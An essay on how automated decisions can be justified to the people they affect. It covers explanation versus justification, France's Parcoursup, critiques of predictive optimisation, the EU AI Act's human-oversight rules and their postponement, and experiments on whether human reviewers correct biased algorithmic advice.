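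Even when the goal and constraints are explicit, hardly anyone may want the optimal answer. In 2023, a new bus plan in Louisville, Kentucky, left some pupils with long early-morning walks to their stops. A researcher who studies overreliance on automated systems, quoted in Fortune (2023), said the walks might have been "algorithmically correct" because they met the program's objectives and the constraints of state law. Parents still would not want their children walking that far at 6 a.m.

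Laufer and colleagues also describe a more deliberate misuse, in which someone makes a decision first and then finds an optimisation problem that has it as the solution. This is always possible. Suppose a manager wants North to have exactly 73 appointments, because that is how many a friend's practice there can handle. The manager could reserve 27 appointments for South and maximise admissions prevented, which gives 73 to North. A more impressive way would be this:

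maximise 0.73 ln(0.10n) + 0.27 ln(0.08s), subject to n + s ≤ 100, n > 0 and s > 0

The answer is again 73 for North and 27 for South. With logarithms, each district's share of the appointments equals its share of the weights. The manager can therefore get any division that gives both districts some appointments by using the desired shares as the weights, and a colleague who checked the calculation would find no error.

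There is no sign that Boston did this, since the district announced its main goals before anyone had produced a timetable. Fitting a rule to a decision is also not always dishonest. Managers who feel sure that 60 appointments for North and 40 for South would be fair may look for a rule that explains why, then see whether they can accept what it implies elsewhere. People often reason about morality like this. Honesty depends on whether they would keep to the rule when they disliked the result. If the friend's practice moved to South and the manager then proposed a weight of 0.27 for North, the other managers would have good reason to think that the formula had never guided the decision. This would be easier to notice if the clinic kept a dated record of each weight and the reason for choosing it.

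## What would justify an automated decision to the people it affects?

A dated record of the clinic's weights and thresholds would help patients as well as managers. The patient who narrowly missed the threshold for a nurse's visit and ended up in hospital could use it to find out exactly why nobody came, but still not see why she should accept the decision.

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an explanation and a justification, either of which a person affected by a decision might want. An explanation tells her how the decision came about, and it succeeds if she understands it. A justification gives her reasons to regard the decision as acceptable, which she must be able to endorse even though the decision went against her.

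### An explanation can be correct and change nothing

Tajouri and colleagues' running example is a bank whose model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold. One applicant earns €900 a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. A technique called SHAP splits the applicant's score into a baseline, which is the model's average output, and an amount for each feature:

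0.4 (baseline) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The score is above the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can use the sum to check that the bank has the right income and the right number of defaults. The bank could also name a change that would have altered the result, such as an income of €1,200 and no defaults in the past year, which is more useful for applying again. The applicant can't tell from either answer why the bank chose that threshold.

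Explanations of complex models may be incorrect. LIME, another common technique, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant and reports that formula's weights. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object in *Justifiability and AI* that a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not everywhere, so the next applicant may get a different formula. They regard these explanations as rationalisations of the decisions.

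To justify the refusal, the bank in the example adds that its policy aims to keep people out of debts they cannot afford. It says that the threshold balances this aim against wider access to credit, and that applicants close to it can take a different product or reapply with newer income figures. The applicant could then contest this reasoning by replying that the loan would replace a more expensive debt. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) likewise argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

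European Union law mostly requires organisations to explain automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, they must give people "meaningful information" about the logic of these decisions. The AI Act of 2024 requires transparency, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. Tajouri and colleagues found that neither law defines an explanation or explicitly requires a justification, although the AI Act uses the related language of accountability. Other laws can require more. In the United States, for example, government decisions often need a rational basis.

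### Persuading people is not enough

Tajouri and colleagues base their idea of justification on the work of Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. In Habermas's later work, people act communicatively when they try to reach agreement through the better argument. Perelman held that an argument succeeds by winning over its audience and that no argument binds everyone. A university might defend a rejection by appealing to sound engineering, the law or its own sincere values, but each appeal persuades only people who already give it some weight. Where the two sides' interests conflict, Tajouri and colleagues expect a real exchange of arguments to work best.

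They apply this to university admissions in France. From 2009 a national system assigned applicants to courses. When too many equally good candidates wanted subjects such as law, medicine or psychology, universities often drew lots. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court held that the lotteries had no legal basis. The government replaced the system the following year with Parcoursup. Under Parcoursup, universities assess applicants by their own criteria, some by hand and some with local algorithms, and a matching algorithm assigns the places.

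Applicants file around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. Heads of popular courses may receive 500 to 1,000 requests to explain rejections within a short period, and most rejected candidates get a standard reply. The education ministry offers technical help with the platform and defends it as lawful, but nobody addresses the rejected applicants' belief that a good student deserves a place on the course of his or her choice. Most of these applicants do not dispute the platform's engineering or legality.

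Some of the reasons they receive are also untrue. Regulations forbid universities to choose master's students by their grades, but the director of one law programme said the programme does so in practice. The platform then records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and an admitted candidate's as "excellent". A candidate who reads "satisfactory" has not learned how the university decided and has no reason to accept the outcome.

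Still, a person's refusal to be convinced doesn't show that a decision was wrong. When there are more good candidates than places, some must be rejected, and perhaps no argument would persuade them to accept it. In a 2019 survey, a substantial minority of students, 27 per cent, called Parcoursup unfair.

People also accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer who rejects everyone living outside an affluent neighbourhood and says this is to support the local economy. Many people would find that reasonable, even if the employer's real purpose was to keep out poorer applicants. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) therefore requires that a justification convince the people concerned and that whoever gives it actively look for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The employer would probably fail this test, because the first person asked for an objection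 could point out that the rule excludes poorer applicants.

### What the reasons have to show

To justify an automated decision to the people it affects, decision makers must first show that the rule behind it serves its purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, draws on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness. Officials are arbitrary if they apply rules inconsistently, so that similar people get different results and nobody can plan ahead. They are also arbitrary if they consistently apply a rule that nobody has a good reason for, like a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

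Computers are good at preventing inconsistency, but they will apply the shoe rule as consistently as any other. They can also apply a sensible rule with absurd results. One program that helped decide who should get a state-funded carer had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human official who knew about the amputation would have seen that the rule was defeating its purpose, but the form had no place to record it.

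A rule can serve its aim well even when the institution should not be pursuing that aim. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads. Similarly, if a health authority funds the clinic to look after both districts, the managers cannot defend sending every appointment to North just by showing that this prevents the most admissions.

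The hardest requirement is that the people affected could accept the reasons. In Tajouri and colleagues' summary, Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that those who use algorithms to make decisions owe people justifications based on public reason. Public reason, an idea from John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, requires that the factual and moral standards behind a decision be ones that all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* that statistical predictions used to allocate social goods must themselves be able to serve as public reasons. On this view, the clinic's managers could appeal to illness or waiting times, but not to a religious doctrine that favours people in North.

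This does not require everyone to agree. Neither the case for preventing the most admissions nor the case for reserving appointments for South relies on a private creed, and people on each side can see the force of the other's argument. Public reason would exclude many bad defences of the clinic's program, but it would give us no way to choose between these two.

A resident may disagree more fundamentally, believing that life is sacred and that nobody may ever weigh a chance of survival against comfort or cost. The managers could set this view aside as unreasonable, but the result would then depend mostly on what counts as reasonable, which the managers themselves decide. If they counted every sincere view as reasonable, hardly any reason would be acceptable to everyone. Public reason therefore seems more useful for ruling reasons out than for choosing among those that remain.

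People who cannot agree on a rule may still accept a fair way of choosing one, though they can disagree about procedures too. Drawing lots between equally good candidates treats them equally. Many French applicants might have preferred it to an unexplained rejection, but the court still ruled against it.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues think that one large class of automated decisions, which they call predictive optimisation, will usually be hard to justify. In these cases, an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The clinic's decisions about nurse visits are an example. Its division of appointments between districts doesn't count, because it involves no prediction about a particular person. A program that applies a benefits rule written by hand doesn't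 count either.

Automated decisions are attractive partly because officials no longer seem to need a justification of their own. They name an outcome, and whatever predicts it most accurately becomes the policy. To test whether such systems deliver what their developers promise, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 applications and picked eight especially consequential ones. These included COMPAS, the health-cost score, and tools for hiring, lending and investigating child maltreatment. They then checked each of the eight against seven criticisms.

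| Criticism | Example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, and extra support will not change that |
| The target differs from what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
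| Some outcomes are hard to predict | Epic, a health technology company, claimed an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, but a later study found 0.63 |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had unequal false-positive rates |
| People cannot contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often using incorrect data |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have given some patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

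The accuracy score for sepsis is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. After the study and critical news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

Wang and colleagues report that every criticism applies to every application, but in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. For instance, it came from a similar tool or from the researchers' own analysis. Some of the evidence is thin because companies disclosed so little. The researchers also selected criticisms that challenged developers' claims, and two of them write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* that they began with a hunch that those claims would not hold up.

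That is one reason for Wang and colleagues' main proposal, which is to move the burden of proof to developers. At present, critics have to show that a system does harm. Under the proposal, developers would have to answer 27 questions satisfactorily, two to five on each criticism, before going ahead. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a similar set of questions about whether a tool measures and predicts what its users think it does.

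### Illegitimate, or just not as good as promised?

The paper's central claim changed between versions. In their 2022 abstract, Wang and colleagues wrote that their concerns make predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 abstract, they wrote instead that these concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms".

A system fails on its own terms if it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised, which evidence about performance can establish. Calling a system presumptively illegitimate means that nobody is entitled to use it on people until somebody justifies it, and defending that claim requires a view about what entitles anyone to use power. The 2023 draft connects the two claims with the premise that an automated system must at least achieve its stated goals to be legitimate. The public went along with such systems because of what developers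 promised, so an institution that cannot deliver it has exceeded the power people entrusted to it.

Whether a tool performs as advertised is a separate question from whether an institution is entitled to use it. A court might admit that its risk tool is mediocre, publish the error rates and use it because the alternatives are worse. The court might be entitled to do so even though the tool falls short of its developer's advertising. A tool could also predict crime perfectly but be used by a private company that nobody had authorised to detain people.

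The 2024 wording is easier to defend, since a reader can accept it without a theory of legitimacy. But it isn't a retraction, because the 2023 draft already contained the phrase about failing on its own terms, and the researchers' project page still describes such applications as "illegitimate by default".

### Compared with whom?

Defenders of prediction will point out that the alternative is human judgement, which is noisy, expensive and often biased, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Judges don't have to answer 27 questions before hearing a case, and people can't reliably explain their own thinking either. If a flawed model makes fewer and less biased mistakes than the person it replaces, rejecting it for its flaws would harm the people the critics want to protect.

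The textbook chapter answers that automated decisions should be compared with those of bureaucracies, not lone individuals, because bureaucracies usually decide on loans, benefits and university places. They have rules, records and appeals because people are unreliable. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that we demand reasons from officials "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable". On this argument, the fact that people are inscrutable too is a reason to keep these safeguards when a computer makes the decisions.

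This is a good reply to someone who wants to excuse models from giving reasons, but it does not show that bureaucracies make better decisions. The chapter concedes that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. Anyone choosing between models and bureaucracies would have to compare whole procedures, including how often each goes wrong and what happens to people when it does.

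Wang and colleagues suggest other options: simple published formulas, categories of priority, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The linear predictor that matched COMPAS needed only two pieces of information about each defendant, so a court could easily publish the whole rule. If a simple rule does as well as a complicated model, the court would need some other reason to use a model that defendants cannot check.

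### Who may decide, and how

Even when a rule is excellent, there is still a question about who has the right to impose it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar argues that anyone who governs others must be able to say what their power is for, how they use it and what gives them the right to it. Suppose one person governs three others and always decides well. The others are still at risk if nothing forces the ruler to keep deciding well. They are also not the ruler's equals and do not govern themselves if they cannot hold the ruler to account. Lazar allows exceptions for emergencies but thinks they should be rare.

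Lazar's example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board's power comes from Facebook's unilateral decision to create it, and Lazar thinks authority to govern must come from the governed community through democratic procedures. Private firms do not always need democratic authority for their decisions. Wang and colleagues point out that a rejected job applicant can usually try another employer, while a defendant awaiting trial has only one court. A firm's decisions are more like a government's when the people affected have fewer alternatives.

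In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar also argues that explanation must do more than help one person understand one decision. It must allow reasonably competent members of a community to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. If nobody outside the clinic can find out what its program maximises, the public cannot tell whether the managers have a good justification, even if they do.

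In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called rule by algorithms "algocracy" and warned that it threatens legitimate government, partly because people cannot follow how such systems decide. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate duties it owes the public or rights the public holds. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards developed for human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need a new argument.

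Volkov may be right about an algorithm that rules alone. The argument is harder to apply to existing systems, because the people who choose them, run them and can switch them off have duties. A minister who owes citizens reasons for a decision still owes them those reasons after handing the decision to an algorithm that has no duties of its own.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats opacity as a defect, but uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of whether people recognise power as rightful. People who cannot learn the reasons for a decision will tend to see it as arbitrary, even if it is accurate. Abiri and Volkov could both be right, since a government can lose public confidence without losing its right to govern, or lose that right while keeping public confidence. Where nobody can trace how an output was produced, Abiri would accept an institution publishing stable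 principles for the system, writing short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and offering people a review.

### Trusting a system that nobody understands

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people can trust a model without understanding it, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. Millions of people take paracetamol although scientists do not fully know how it relieves pain. They trust it because of trials, regulators and long experience. Understanding a model does not guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is fair in every respect except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Learning how this rule works would make people trust it less.

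They argue that organ allocation should be judged by whether there are morally persuasive reasons for the resulting distribution. They compare this to an appeal court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the judge's true motives were. This fits the distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. If the clinic could show that its nurse visits go to the people who benefit most, and that this is a fair aim, a patient might reasonably accept the system without knowing how the model weighs blood pressure against age.

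The comparison with paracetamol has limits, though. People agree on what a painkiller is for, and researchers can see whether it works in those who take it. But a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Wang and colleagues note that the lender Upstart has default data only for people who received loans, so the evidence that its model is reliable is weakest for the applicants it refused, who have the most reason to complain.

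The red sports car example also supports the case for understanding. People lose trust in that rule because they can read it and find the flaw. If an opaque model applied the same penalty, a tester would find it only by thinking to compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else. A model that is reliable on average can also be wrong about someone whose records contain a mistake. That person needs to know which facts affected the decision, even if the system as a whole is well justified. Babic and colleagues are right that people don't always need to understand how a system works, but people do need some access to its workings when outcomes cannot reveal the errors.

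### Albania's public contracts

Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will choose the winner of every public supply contract. These contracts are worth more than a billion dollars a year, and the government wants to end corruption and bias by taking the choice away from officials. Michael Livermore, a law professor, discusses the plan in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, responding to an article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota. Schmidt and Sorota fear that people whose democratic institutions are failing may welcome rule by algorithm without insisting on transparency or a way to challenge decisions.

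The aim is easy to defend, since hardly anybody would openly argue for corruption. Whether the system would reduce corruption is less certain. An official could no longer hand a contract to a relative at the last step, but somebody still has to write the criteria and enter the bids, and corruption could move to those steps. The government could test the system on past contracts, but past awards are a poor guide to who should have won if many of them were corrupt. A losing company that sees neither the criteria nor its own score cannot tell whether it lost fairly.

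Livermore thinks procurement may be one of the better places to rely on an algorithm, because most of it consists of matching bids to requirements. But Livermore's deeper worry is that algorithms could remove the friction liberal democracies depend on, such as officials who object, delay and demand reasons before they carry out an order, and better design would not resolve this. Livermore would keep the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions where people can still resist in these ways, and proposes "algoarchy" for a system that has eliminated such resistance. Even procurement can be political, because officials sometimes direct contracts to newer communities to bring those communities into public life, and this can build alliances that challenge the government of the day.

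An official who can quietly favour a struggling community can also quietly favour a cousin, so it is difficult to allow the first kind of discretion without the second. Parliament could add help for struggling communities to the published criteria, where losing bidders could read it and object. But the governing coalition would usually control the criteria, and the officials Livermore wants to protect may need to act against the coalition's wishes.

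## Can a human reviewer bring the moral question back?

A common way to keep officials who can object is to have the algorithm recommend and a person decide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for similar arrangements. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

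Human oversight here means that a person reviews an algorithm's individual outputs and can override them. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight meaningful when the reviewer actively improves decisions rather than merely completing a formality. It calls oversight effective when it improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Neither definition covers whether the reviewer should question the rule the algorithm applies.

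### What a reviewer can question

Suppose a nurse checks the clinic's list before any home visits and sees that the patient with a 19 per cent risk is just below the threshold. The nurse may notice that the patient's record omits a recent fall and correct it, or know that the patient lives alone and make an exception. But nothing in the patient's file bears on whether the clinic is right to treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the nurse thinks a miss is five times as bad, every patient with a risk above about 17 per cent should get a visit, not just this one.

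But a nurse who acted on that view would create the same problem as judges who each choose their own threshold. Reviewers therefore have a good reason not to change the rule for individual patients, so somebody else has to examine it.

Some reviews exclude moral questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for court rulings against debtors who had not responded to a claim. They checked requirements such as the debtor's address and the chain of ownership of the debt. People with AI help tended to rely slightly too much on its incorrect recommendations. Even a reviewer who got every item right would not have considered whether courts should order people to pay because they failed to reply.

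### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has a detailed rule on human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must supply each system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate:

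- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

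Most of these abilities concern whether the system is working properly. The power to override is broader, since a reviewer could use it to protect someone's rights even when the prediction is accurate. But it applies to "any particular situation", and Article 14 takes the system's intended purpose as given. A reviewer at a bank could reject a discriminatory recommendation, but Article 14 does not entitle them to change the bank's lending policy.

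None of these duties applies yet. The original law would have imposed them on most high-risk systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a company could keep using an old hiring tool without ever having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

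The regulation gives missing technical standards, which were supposed to explain how developers could comply, as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

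### Reviewers who knew the advice was discriminatory

In an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, the European Commission's research centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

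The applicants were members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained models on the results to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

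Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Among the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grade that the model gave each applicant for being male or female.

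The professionals followed neither model very closely, and they followed the generic one no less than the fair one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model it came from.

This weak influence still changed who was at a disadvantage. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices to the same extent in all three groups.

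These professionals constantly overrode the computer's recommendations, although the usual fear about oversight is that people will approve whatever it recommends. They did not do so because the recommendations were discriminatory. Their overrides often favoured the kind of applicant they already preferred, so an override did not show that anyone had considered fairness.

The setting may have contributed to the result. Participants earned money for picking good performers, and nobody asked them to justify their choices to a rejected applicant. But real employers also reward staff for results, and follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that such pressures matter. The interviewees told Gaudeul's team that they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted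 with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, though it is easy to understand. A loan officer who refuses to apply the bank's policy because it seems unfair takes a personal risk, and the next loan officer will probably apply it anyway. The team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends that organisations monitor the results of human and AI decisions together, show reviewers data on their own biases, and let them explain their overrides.

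### Equally good candidates and a biased list

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, recruited online, to screen job applicants in 1,526 scenarios. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which the participant chose that candidate, because the participant had probably not been paying attention. A participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates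 had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

Participants first chose without AI. They then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. A severely biased list recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

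| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions. When a severely biased list favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without AI.

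One intervention that looked promising was having some participants take an implicit association test before they screened the CVs. This test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar ones in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job by about 13 per cent. However, this was a trend, and none of the direct comparisons between particular groups was statistically significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended. The test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them better at resisting biased recommendations.

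Wilson and colleagues' participants had little reason to disagree with the AI because the candidates were equally good. Following the recommendation was an easy way to break a tie, and the experiment does not show that people would have accepted a worse candidate. The bias was also hard to recognise from a single list. An AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, so a manager would need to see many lists, perhaps 50 with the same result, to tell that the AI was biased. Reviewers who work on one case at a time will therefore struggle to find unfairness that appears only across many cases.

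### When reviewers do correct errors

Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have done better. When staff there decide which calls about children to investigate, a tool gives them a score for the risk that the child will later be removed from home because of abuse or neglect. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They had information from the call as well as the score. Supervisors had full discretion over the decision. The county provided training, and it required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

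*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found that recruiters improved on an AI. On its measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the shortlists recruiters made from them scored 0.791. Reviewing the recommendations therefore corrected much of their bias, but recruiters who searched without the AI did slightly better, at 0.813. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates, which Wilson's participants could not do.

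Judges differ in how well they improve on an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A model that included additional information about the cases predicted these judges' decisions better and weaker judges' decisions worse. The better judges seem to have used the extra information well, while the others were responding to something else.

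A small calculation shows why extra information matters. Suppose the clinic's model is right about 90 patients in 100, a nurse working alone is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients, with the model right about 18 of them and the nurse right about 8. If the nurse overrides the model every time they disagree, she will correct 8 mistakes and introduce 18. To do better than the model, she needs a way to tell which disagreements are among the 8, such as having seen an injury that is not in the records.

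Even the successful reviewers were correcting outputs against a standard someone else had chosen. The Allegheny staff caught wrong scores, but their overrides did not settle whether the county should score families at all. Where people disagree about the standard, it may be unclear what counts as an error. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of university admissions, points out that these decisions often have no single correct answer and require weighing criteria that have no common scale.

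### Green's case against relying on reviewers

One of Green's two criticisms of the 41 policies is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an organisation can have someone approve every output without reading it. Giving people real discretion has often not helped either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

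Policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight usually expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. But studies have found that explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training. People also give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. A judge who sees a risk score, for example, tends to pay more attention to risk and less to other considerations, often without noticing.

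A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be making worse predictions, or may think a crime by someone on release is worse than the algorithm's threshold implies. Calling those overrides harmful therefore requires a judgment about how bad it is to detain someone who would not have offended, compared with releasing someone who does. Treating defendants with the same score differently because of their race is much harder to defend.

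Newer research is also more mixed than Green's survey. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites recent work in real institutions suggesting that experts can correct algorithms, but also an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, which told non-experts making parole decisions how biased the AI was, and reports that their decisions were fairer. Green accepts that better designs could help, such as making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. It is therefore too strong to say that people cannot oversee algorithms, but an agency should not assume that its own staff can.

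Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court still has to address its own concerns about their accuracy and fairness.

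Oversight can also move blame to the people with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not decided to buy it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed them too.

These cases show officials using human oversight to defend an algorithm, but not that governments would have rejected the same algorithms without it. Finding that out would require comparing similar agencies with and without an oversight policy. Green's argument about perfect reviewers does not depend on the answer. If a surveillance system violates people's rights, a reviewer who removes every false match will make it more accurate but no more acceptable.

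### Asking the question before anyone uses the system

Green proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard instead of human review, though he does not want to abolish human review. Institutional oversight is a two-stage process in which an organisation or public body reviews whether and how an agency may use an algorithm.

In the first stage, the agency publishes a written justification. In it, the agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests show that the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the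 agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The agency must also test the human reviewers. Researchers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then repeat them with the professionals who would use the system. The clinic could give its nurses old files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the errors they catch. If the nurses missed most of the errors, the managers could not cite them as a safeguard.

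In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body must review and approve the justification before the agency may use the algorithm. At a public meeting about the clinic, residents of South could ask why the threshold is 20 per cent or why the program counts only admissions. They would be questioning a rule that applies to everyone and that the nurse could not reasonably change for one patient.

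This depends on what the agency must report. Green's tests cover accuracy, fairness, transparency and whether the data measure the intended outcome. A clinic could pass all of them without explaining why it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so the agency should also have to list and justify such choices in its report.

### Has anyone tried it?

The closest law that Green describes is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments first publish reports on the technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses these at a public meeting before voting. The ordinance covers only surveillance, and Green does not say that it requires experiments on whether staff can catch the technology's mistakes.

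Green suggests adapting the American "notice-and-comment" procedure for state and national agencies. An agency that wants a new regulation must announce it, invite comments and justify the final version in light of them, and courts often check whether it responded. The public can comment on the regulation but does not vote on it. The AI Act bans certain practices outright, but it does not require elected bodies to approve each public authority's system.

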